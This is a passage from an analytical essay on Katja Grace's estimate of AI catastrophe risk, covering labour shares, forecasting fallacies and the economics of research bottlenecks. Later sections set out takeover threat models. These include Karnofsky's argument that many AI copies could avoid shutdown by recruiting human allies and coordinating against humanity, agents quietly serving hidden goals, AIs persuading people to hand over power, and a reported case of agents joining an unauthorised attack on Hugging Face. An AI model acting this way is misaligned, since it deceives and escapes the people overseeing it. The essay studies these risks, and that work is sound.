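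0.142 > 0.716 × *h*, so *h* < 0.2

With these averages, the outcome depends on whether people devote more or less than about a fifth of their thinking to good futures. Grace made up a figure for that share too, but didn't give it in the talk.

### From an average share to a count of worlds

After making her slides, Grace built a model that allowed a range of values for each quantity. In 27% of the possible worlds it covered, more cognitive labour went to bad futures than to good ones. That 27% is a probability, whereas the 14% on her slide is an average share of labour, so the two cannot be compared directly.

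The same average value of *b* can give very different chances that the bad side leads. Suppose *g* is 20% in every world, *b* averages 14% across worlds, and R is so large that human labour hardly counts. If *b* is 14% in every world, the bad side never leads. If *b* is 40% in 27% of worlds and 4.4% in the rest, the bad side leads in 27% of worlds. If *b* is 21% in two-thirds of worlds and zero in the others, the bad side leads in two-thirds. Under these assumptions, the chance can be anything from zero to just under 70%.

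Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warned that averages can mislead when the probabilities behind them are very uncertain. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. A commenter in the essay's online discussion pointed out that an ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%. Bates had averaged the odds by multiplying them together and taking a root, which gives much less weight to a few high-risk worlds than an ordinary average does. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the ordinary average is 25%, but his method gives about 9%.

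The ordinary average seems right for deciding what odds to accept in a bet, because catastrophe would happen in a quarter of such cases. Grace's 27% is also an ordinary average, since it comes from counting the worlds in which the bad side has more labour.

How risk is spread across possible worlds also matters for deciding what to do. The same commenter said a 10% risk could mean a 19% risk in half of worlds and 1% in the other half, or 99.1% in a tenth of worlds and 0.1% in the rest. In the second case, people can do very little once they know which kind of world they are in, because the outcome is almost fixed by then. But influencing which kind of world they end up in would be extremely valuable. Grace said people can influence some of her own parameters in this way. For example, research into what happens inside AI systems could make it easier to give them the goals people want.

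She then reduced 27% to about 18%, mainly because agents with different bad goals might work against each other, and because money and property matter as well as thinking. If this kind of bad future requires the bad side to have more labour, these figures imply that such an advantage leads to a bad future about two-thirds of the time. Her overall probability of doom, including other ways AI could ruin the future, was 19%. She told her audience not to pay much attention to that number, since she might change it the next day.

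### Where the size still matters

The size of R matters most while AI still does less thinking than people, or only a little more. Grace had made this point in 2022, some months before the talk, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argued that the usual case for AI risk had left open how much new cognitive labour there would be, although that amount affects whether AI systems could take over. They probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day human civilisations.

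She also described a future in which AI at first does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, most of it on the tasks people intended. Over several decades AI comes to do most of the thinking, but by then people have long experience dealing with its attempts to gain power. She thought such a long early period would probably prevent sudden extinction and improve people's chances of controlling a slower takeover.

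This is consistent with her talk, where she asked which side would have more labour "at some time", a question for which only the long run matters. But two futures with the same long-run shares could carry very different risks if people have thirty years to prepare in one and three in the other.

The exact size also matters when *b* and *g* are close together, because the threshold is then very high. The next table shows how long after parity the bad side takes the lead, with *b* still at 14% and *h* at 50%. It uses two of the AI labour growth rates from the earlier calculation of how long AI would take to catch up, again with human labour growing by 4% a year.

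| *g* | R at which the bad side takes the lead | Years after parity, if AI labour grows fivefold a year | Years after parity, if it grows 24% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 13% | 50 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 13.9% | 500 | 4 | 35 |
| 14% or more | never | never | never |

With fivefold growth, R reaches even a threshold of 500 within a few years. With slow growth, that takes longer than most careers, and R could stop rising first. The table also suggests that the outcome of a close contest would be impossible to predict. The threshold is 500 when *g* is 13.9%, but no value of R is high enough when *g* is 14%, and nobody can estimate these shares to within a tenth of a percentage point.

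All of this assumes that *b* and *g* stay the same as R grows, which is probably the weakest part of the reconstruction. Grace listed two reasons why agents might gain a larger share over time. They waste less effort working against themselves, and more agentic systems may outcompete less agentic ones. Some people think strongly agentic systems would eventually do nearly all AI thinking as a result, but Grace was less sure. AI systems might also become harder to supervise as their number grows, which would raise *b*, or people might put a growing share of AI labour into making other AI systems safe, which would raise *g*. A forecast would then need to include the size of R, because the shares would depend on it.

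### If AI labour might never become plentiful

Leaving R out also means treating it as certain that AI will do far more thinking than people. If that is uncertain, the estimate should include the probability that it happens:

risk = P(plentiful) × P(bad future, if plentiful) + P(not plentiful) × P(bad future, if not plentiful)

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, which can serve as a rough stand-in for the first probability. Treating Grace's 18% as the risk if AI labour becomes plentiful gives:

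80% × 18% = 14.4%

(Its resemblance to her 14% share of labour is a coincidence.) If AI were much less dangerous when scarce, the second part of the formula would add very little, for example 0.2 percentage points at a 1% risk. So this much doubt about the premise lowers the estimate by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in her other inputs.

A deadline makes a bigger difference. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain from power. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming in each case that the earlier ones had happened:

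| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
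| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, or about 8% without the first step. He could not leave that step out, because he thought there was a 35% chance that it wouldn't happen by 2070. Grace can much more easily defend treating her first step as certain, because her "eventually" has no deadline. If she had asked about the risk by 2050, she would have needed a probability that AI thinking becomes plentiful by then.

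### The multiple stage fallacy

Grace said her estimate probably commits the "multiple stage fallacy", although she guessed that this was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, uses this name for making almost any outcome look unlikely by listing many steps that must happen first, giving each one a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a very small number.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, uses a prediction by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance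 at 75%.

The entry describes three problems with this approach, which Yudkowsky called "a doomed methodology". First, people don't adjust later probabilities enough for what it would mean if the earlier stages had happened. Anyone who saw Trump win four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, but it is hard to learn that by imagining it. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates that the contested convention in Silver's sixth stage never took place. Third, people tend to avoid very high and very low probabilities, so adding more stages pushes the result towards zero.

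Jeff Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps and knew of no other likely route to revival. He admitted that it is very hard to imagine having fully absorbed several surprising events, but he thought that going through the steps still helps because people otherwise have little to base a guess on. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the proportions who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure those proportions, though, while nobody has measured any of the quantities in Grace's estimate.

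Carlsmith had similar worries about his own six steps. He noted that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen without making them more likely. He also regarded his 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his steps didn't. In May 2022, about a year after he first released the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The fallacy applies less directly to Grace's estimate. Most of her numbers are shares of labour, and multiplying a share by a share of that share is correct. She also allowed for a second route by adding the tools' thinking that agents take over. Leaving out R helps too, because another moderate probability would lower the total. Treating R's growth as certain is the kind of confident judgement that Yudkowsky thinks people are too reluctant to make, and the growth rates partly support it.

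But her estimate has the problem of linked steps. If people find AI systems hard to control, agents will probably take over more of the thinking and also have worse goals. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, agents control 10% of AI thinking, and 10% of their goals are bad. In the other, they control 46.8%, and 90% of their goals are bad. On average they control 28.4%, and half their goals are bad, just as in Grace's estimate. Yet the average share of thinking that serves bad goals is:

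(10% × 10% + 46.8% × 90%) ÷ 2 ≈ 21.6%

This is one and a half times the 14.2% you get by multiplying the averages. Her later model, which used ranges, could have allowed for such links, but she didn't say in the talk whether it did.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that the opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who lists many separate ways for a disaster to happen, and slightly overestimates the chance of each, can make the disaster look likely. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total of 40%, but if the true chance of each is 1%, the total is under 10%. This error can't affect Grace's estimate very much, because the other routes together added only about one percentage point to her 18%.

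Researchers also disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires more conditions to be met. People who discussed *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's model was too optimistic because catastrophe happens in it only if every one of a series of failures occurs. They preferred to balance this approach with one in which survival requires a series of successes, rather than simply switch to the second.

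Some critics object to giving probabilities at all. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, forecasters have no useful set of past cases to learn from, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor guides to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a serious objection to relying on 14%, 18% or 19%. The algebra still holds for any values of *b*, *g* and *h*, but the lack of past cases makes it harder to know whether *b* will be larger than *g*.

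## Whether much more thinking brings much larger effects

Grace compares how much thinking AI and people will do, but the future depends on what that thinking achieves. The best evidence comes from research, where economists find that progress rises more slowly than effort. So if AI does a thousand times as much thinking as people, the effect may be less than a thousand times what it would be if AI only matched them.

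### Diminishing returns to research

New ideas in a field tend to take more and more work, because researchers find the easy ones first. Economists call this "fishing out". *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work, which is called "stepping on toes".

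MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put both effects into an equation that economists call an idea production function:

yearly growth of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. λ (lambda) stands for duplication and is set at 0.75, so twice the effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. β (beta) stands for fishing out and is set at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same effort makes progress only about a fifth as fast. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

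The table applies their equation to a decade in which research effort jumps at the start and then stays at its new level. An ordinary year of progress means 1.25% growth.

| Research effort | Speed of progress at the start | Ordinary years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 9 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 14 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 33 |
| 100 times | 32 | 78 |
| 1,000 times | 178 | 133 |
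| 1,000,000 times | 32,000 | 305 |

Doubling the effort adds about 5 years of progress, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about 125. The thousandfold increase adds about a thousand times as much effort as doubling does, but only about 25 times as much progress. Beyond a hundredfold increase, each further factor of ten adds a little under 60 years.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse asked how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. As an illustration, if the century after 1925 had gone ten times as fast, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. They calculated the answer in two steps:

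1. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5.
2. To keep up that speed as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow ten times as fast as usual, or 40% a year. Over ten years this is a factor of 1.4^10 ≈ 29.

Multiplying the two gives about 620, which they round to "600 or more". They equate this with roughly one doubling a year, although ten annual doublings would give 1,024. If effort grows at a constant rate with no jump at the start, their equation requires a factor of more than 2,500, or about 2.2 a year. The required factor depends on timing because effort that arrives early has longer to produce results.

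All of these figures are tiny compared with their conservative projection, in which AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after parity. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. (An exact solution of the equation gives about 280.)

The result depends heavily on λ, which is hard to estimate. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute about half of the apparent duplication to falling average ability, since the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI, which would make progress faster.

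But nobody has observed what happens when research effort rises ten million-fold, and a different equation that also fits small changes gives a much lower answer. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider making progress rise with the logarithm of effort. Under this rule, doubling the effort still makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, but a thousandfold increase makes it only about 6 times as fast, and a ten million-fold increase about 13 times. That is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, and it ignores fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear under this rule.

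### When something other than thinking is scarce

Besides thinking, research needs laboratories, materials, test subjects and time, and most of the economy needs machines and people who can use their hands. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement tenfold, to a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. This assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of physical inputs. Whether it can depends on how easily thinking replaces the other inputs.

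Suppose thinking (L) and physical inputs (K) combine like this:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

If L and K are both 1, output (Y) is 1. If K stays at 1 and L doubles, output rises to 1.33. As L increases without limit, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so even unlimited thinking would only double output. If the two inputs could fully replace each other, so that Y = 0.5L + 0.5K, a thousand times the thinking would raise output about 500-fold.

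Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one input caps output, however much there is of the other. The table shows output for four values of σ, with K fixed at 1 and each input given equal weight.

| Thinking (L) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
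|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

The first column of results comes from the equation above. The second matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which applies the same kind of formula to AI research, with computing power as the scarce input. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

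In the table, doubling thinking gives almost the same result whatever σ is, but a thousandfold increase gives anything from 2 to 500. Historical data mostly cover modest changes, so they are a poor guide to which column is right. Even a good estimate of σ from the past might not apply to a thousandfold increase, because people would have much stronger reasons to find ways around the shortage.

AI research already seems to have a bottleneck of this kind. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme perhaps five times as fast. Digital researchers would compete with experiments for the same chips. The article therefore argues that if their ideas are no better than those of the best humans, an AI company should run no digital researchers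 and leave the chips for experiments.

The bottleneck is stronger in some fields than in others. A mathematician may need little more than thinking, but someone testing a cancer drug has to wait to see whether patients live longer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones shows that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress.

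### Weak links in the economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks, all of them essential, so that the weakest links limit total output. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, output is multiplied by:

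(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This gives the doubling in the earlier example when *s* and σ are both one half. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They use a share of one third for all the thinking a remote worker could do at a computer, and infinite productivity at these tasks would then raise output by only 18%.

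The 18% depends heavily on σ. In the same calculation, output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, more than triples if σ is 0.75, and has no limit if σ is 1. The calculation also holds the other tasks fixed. If former desk workers moved into nursing or construction, those tasks would limit output less.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Better machines therefore helped mainly because firms gave them more kinds of work. The estimate is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they themselves call heroic. With a σ of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%.

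They then simulated the future. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means only that the equations no longer describe anything real. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

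*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. The two groups also disagree about timing. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which growth is 13% in 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than they do. Inference Magazine also takes bottlenecks seriously, but expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Even 3 points would more than double the growth rate of a rich country.

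### If computers can do all the essential work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a different long-run result by assuming that no weak link is permanent. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough compute, even if some kinds need so much that people remain cheaper. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

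He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. He suggests producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as possible examples. Other work, perhaps including arts and crafts, is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it.

Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If they did only some of it and people did the rest, the computers' part would keep growing while the human part stayed fixed, wasting more and more compute. At some point it would be better to move compute to the human part, which is limiting output. People may go on doing the same work, and each of them still adds to output, but the economy can grow without more of them.

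From then on, output grows as fast as compute. In terms of the earlier example, K grows along with L, so a thousand times the compute produces about a thousand times the output. When AI also does all the bottleneck work in science, technological progress depends on the growth of compute, but in this model progress never becomes infinite.

In the model, labour's share of income also can't exceed human labour's share of all compute, counting each person as the compute needed to replace them. If AI supplied a thousand times as much compute as people, workers would get at most about 0.1% of total income. Restrepo still expects average wages to be higher than they were before AGI, because each worker frees compute for other valuable uses.

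The result relies on treating compute as a bundle that includes the energy and machines for physical work. Restrepo therefore assumes the physical bottleneck goes away, and doesn't try to show how or when. Jones and Tonetti ask how quickly the economy reaches that point, and in their simulations the last few tasks account for most of the delay. By their formula, if machines took over 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people always did the other 5%, output would rise less than fourfold at a σ of 0.3.

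### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

Even research that needs no laboratory may not be able to use millions of researchers at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second, identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

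He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, with each round depending on the last. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

AI research has the same difficulty. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. If a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, even unlimited researchers can make the project at most ten times as fast. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from each other's results.

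Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. In time, developers should be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Individual systems can also become more intelligent, which helps even if their number stays the same.

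His argument bears most directly on the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software that AI runs on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how the usual model of this loop follows from the idea production function. If AI does the research, research effort equals compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of AI software, which now takes the place of A. Replacing S with C × A turns the equation into:

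yearly growth of software efficiency = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With compute fixed, growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. With the economy-wide values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, the feedback loop would fade quickly. Returns to software research seem much higher than those values imply, which is why Davidson and Houlden thought acceleration somewhat more likely than not.

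Trammell argues that this comparison is incomplete because it assumes research can absorb any number of researchers. The usual result holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves even more slowly, growth may rise to a higher rate and stay there.

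Nobody knows which of these cases applies. Trammell says the limits won't necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion, and he still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. This test would show when extra agents start repeating work, although the result for one small problem might not hold for all of science.

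### Ways around the physical limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical work and waiting will slow progress, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that some fields need few experiments. They count overall progress as the average across fields, and mathematics, computer science and parts of biology that rely on simulation could advance enormously even if medicine and particle physics stood still. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match a single year of its output, although laboratory work also reveals details that the program doesn't.

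Economists who believe in weak links would object to the averaging. A thousand new theorems don't make up for a shortage of houses, so a century's worth of new ideas could bring a country much less than a century's worth of economic growth. The average may be fair for mathematics or software, but the weak-link view seems closer to the truth for living standards.

Abundant thinking can also get more out of each experiment. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing which experiments to run, analysing the results and re-examining old data. In the production example, this is like having more K. If better planning made every experiment ten times as useful, the ceiling on output would rise from 2 to 20. But better planning has limits too. For example, it can't speed up the disease in a trial that tracks whether patients' cancer returns.

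The largest effect would come from robots, because they would let machines produce more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots mine materials and build factories, power stations and more robots, so human labour no longer limits growth. They say general-purpose robots are currently about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but expect AI to improve their control and mass production to make them cheaper. Solar panels, for example, became more than 200 times cheaper per watt after 1976 as installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of roughly a quarter for each doubling of capacity.

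The fall in solar prices also took decades, and earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but according to Inference Magazine, electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the start would be fairly gradual, because people would have to build the first capable robots. Physical limits are therefore a strong argument against an immediate explosion in output, but a weaker one against very large effects over several decades.

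### What slower progress would mean for risk

In the production example, a thousand times the thinking produced only twice the output. This is a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, and some people might also take it as a reason to worry less about AI with bad goals. If every design for a new weapon or factory needs months of testing, people have more time to notice a problem and respond, and Grace thought that a long early period would improve their chances.

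A delay that affects everyone has much less effect on who is ahead. If both sides have to wait a month for each experiment, the side with more thinking can still choose better experiments and learn more from the results. Diminishing returns narrow its lead but don't reverse it. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, a side with a thousand times the research effort makes progress 178 times as fast from the same starting point. Under the logarithmic rule, it might be only 6 times as fast.

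Weak links may even make some dangers greater. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Large harms could therefore arrive before large gains. Machines have to take over nearly all of an economy's essential tasks to make it grow much faster, but a bad actor might seriously harm it with an AI system that was superhuman only at software, by using it against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

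The lead is less secure if each side depends on its own physical inputs. Suppose one side has 1,000 units of thinking, the other has 10, and each has one unit of machines. The equation from the earlier example gives outputs of about 2.0 and 1.8, so a hundredfold lead in thinking brings only about a 10% lead in output. If the side with more thinking had half as many machines, its output would be about 1.0, below the other side's 1.8.

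## Whether those who control most of the thinking control the future

A lead in thinking decides the future only if it brings influence over things like laws, property and armed force. This is true even if a shortage of machines or experiments has narrowed the lead. Grace assumes in the comparison that a lead in thinking roughly does bring such influence.

This assumption is about who directs the thinking, which may not be who does it. By the guesses in her talk, people would direct about 72% of AI thinking. If AI did 100 times as much thinking as people, people would do only about 1% of all thinking but would still direct about 72% of it. Similarly, the staff of a large company do nearly all of its thinking, while its owners and managers decide what most of that thinking is for.

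### The argument from numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat", Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumed only a system that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer, whereas earlier writers had usually imagined a superintelligence with abilities no human has.

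His count uses the same shortcut as Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. He based his figures for training and running the system on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague, and assumed that such a system arrives fairly early, around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of the report's central estimate. The computing that went into training could therefore run the system for:

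10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky put this at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes, because a developer that needs fewer computers for training has fewer on which to run copies. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first AI that could take over AI research would take 10²⁸ FLOP, and the same division then gives only about 3 million copies. But if that number grew fivefold a year, it would reach 300 million in about three years.

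Even 300 million human-level AI workers would do much less thinking than humanity. But Karnofsky thought there could soon be billions, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

People could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for hostile AI systems, but he thought a large population of them would probably get around it, for example by recruiting human allies to rent computers for them. He also doubted that early warning signs would be enough, because rebels in a revolution mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail and wait until enough of them can act together.

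His conclusion, though, assumes that AI systems around the world work together to overthrow humanity, and he left the question of why they would do so for later essays. He defended the claim about AI no smarter than people again in an interview, Wiblin and Harris' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). The number of AI systems is a strong argument if they are united against people, but if they aren't, the 300 million copies could simply work as employees.

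### Losing influence without a fight

Grace (2026) argued in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that people could also lose influence without anyone attacking them. People usually turn competence into influence by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If AI agents with different goals did all of these things better, she would expect people to lose influence in each of these areas.

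She thinks that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be terrible but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion. She allows that unemployment and extinction can occur separately. AI that cared about people in the right way might leave them without work but safe, and an extremely capable system might kill everyone while they still had jobs. She expects the two to go together more often, with the agents' aims winning out "in a trillion small familiar ways".

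Losing jobs to AI might not mean losing control of everything else. Retired people do no paid work, and most are less persuasive than a professional lobbyist, but they vote, own property and receive pensions, and the law protects all of this regardless of how competent they are. Grace would answer that people who can't compete have only as much power as the powerful choose to grant them, so the outcome depends on whether AI cares about people. But the powerful might also be other people, who own the AI and have to obey the law.

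### Who owns the AI

Grace had made the case for ownership herself in her 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts. She argued that most of a person's power comes from buying a small share of what society has produced. An AI system that sells its work adds to what society has, and would gain power mainly through its wages. But AI systems probably won't receive wages, because they don't need to be paid to work, so the money will go to their owners. The systems may also lack the legal rights they would need to trade or take part in politics.

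People also have a large influence on which AI systems exist. In a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace discussed the worry that AI systems with long-term goals will outlast the rest. She agreed that there is some selection of this kind, but thought that selection for usefulness to people might matter more. Cows, for example, don't have very long-term goals, but people breed them in large numbers because they taste good.

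Ownership gives people influence only if they can direct what they own. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents owned by OpenAI joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An agent can also serve its own ends while doing its job. Grace gives the example of a system that writes good advertisements but words them to slightly advance its own goals.

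People might even give up control willingly. Grace described a future in which AI systems can't vote, own property or get paid, and almost everyone distrusts them. But the systems are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from talking, so there is a constant risk that people will believe them when they claim to be an oppressed minority, and hand them power.

### Whether AI agents would be on the same side

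Many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to his own, which assumed that AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together against humanity. In that case, he wrote, what matters is how many AI systems there are and what resources they have, compared with people.

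If the agents serving bad futures don't work together, their combined share can be misleading. In an earlier example, 14% of AI labour serves bad futures and 10% serves good ones (the shares *b* and *g*), so the bad side leads once AI does enough of the thinking. Suppose the 14% is split equally between two groups whose goals conflict. Each group then has 7%, less than the good side's 10%. This is one reason Grace lowered her estimate in the talk.

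She had described such a world in 2022. Some AI systems trade shares or make films, and others direct traffic, try to make Walmart more profitable or try to win an election for the Democrats. With such different aims, they have no obvious reason to unite.

But there may be far fewer sets of goals than agents. Copies of a model share whatever goals its training produced, so if most agents ran on a handful of models, they might fall into a handful of groups. Agents with conflicting goals could also cooperate for a time, because both sides might want people to stop restricting them. But either side might prefer an alliance with people, who control the law and most property. There is little evidence about which is more likely. Even if rival AI systems restrained one another, people might have little say in what those systems agreed on.

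### People with AI tools

AI agents will compete with people who have AI of their own. Grace's 2022 list includes the example of an AI agent that makes pictures. It would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people can always get an agent's abilities as tools, agents may never be far ahead of people.

She thought agents might have three advantages over a person with tools:

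- Developers may not be able to build some abilities without producing an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal, so it can take that goal into account at every step.
- An agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool.

The last of these mostly affects small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but has no real advantage when buying a house, because anyone can take the time to use a calculator. Grace therefore imagined agents doing best where events move fast, while people with tools still did much of advanced science. Because employers can't check what an agent really wants, they might also choose people with tools.

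A reader commented on the essay that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat a person working with one, and the person will only slow things down. That may well be true of the work itself, but the person also decides what the work is for, and removing them could change whose goals it serves.

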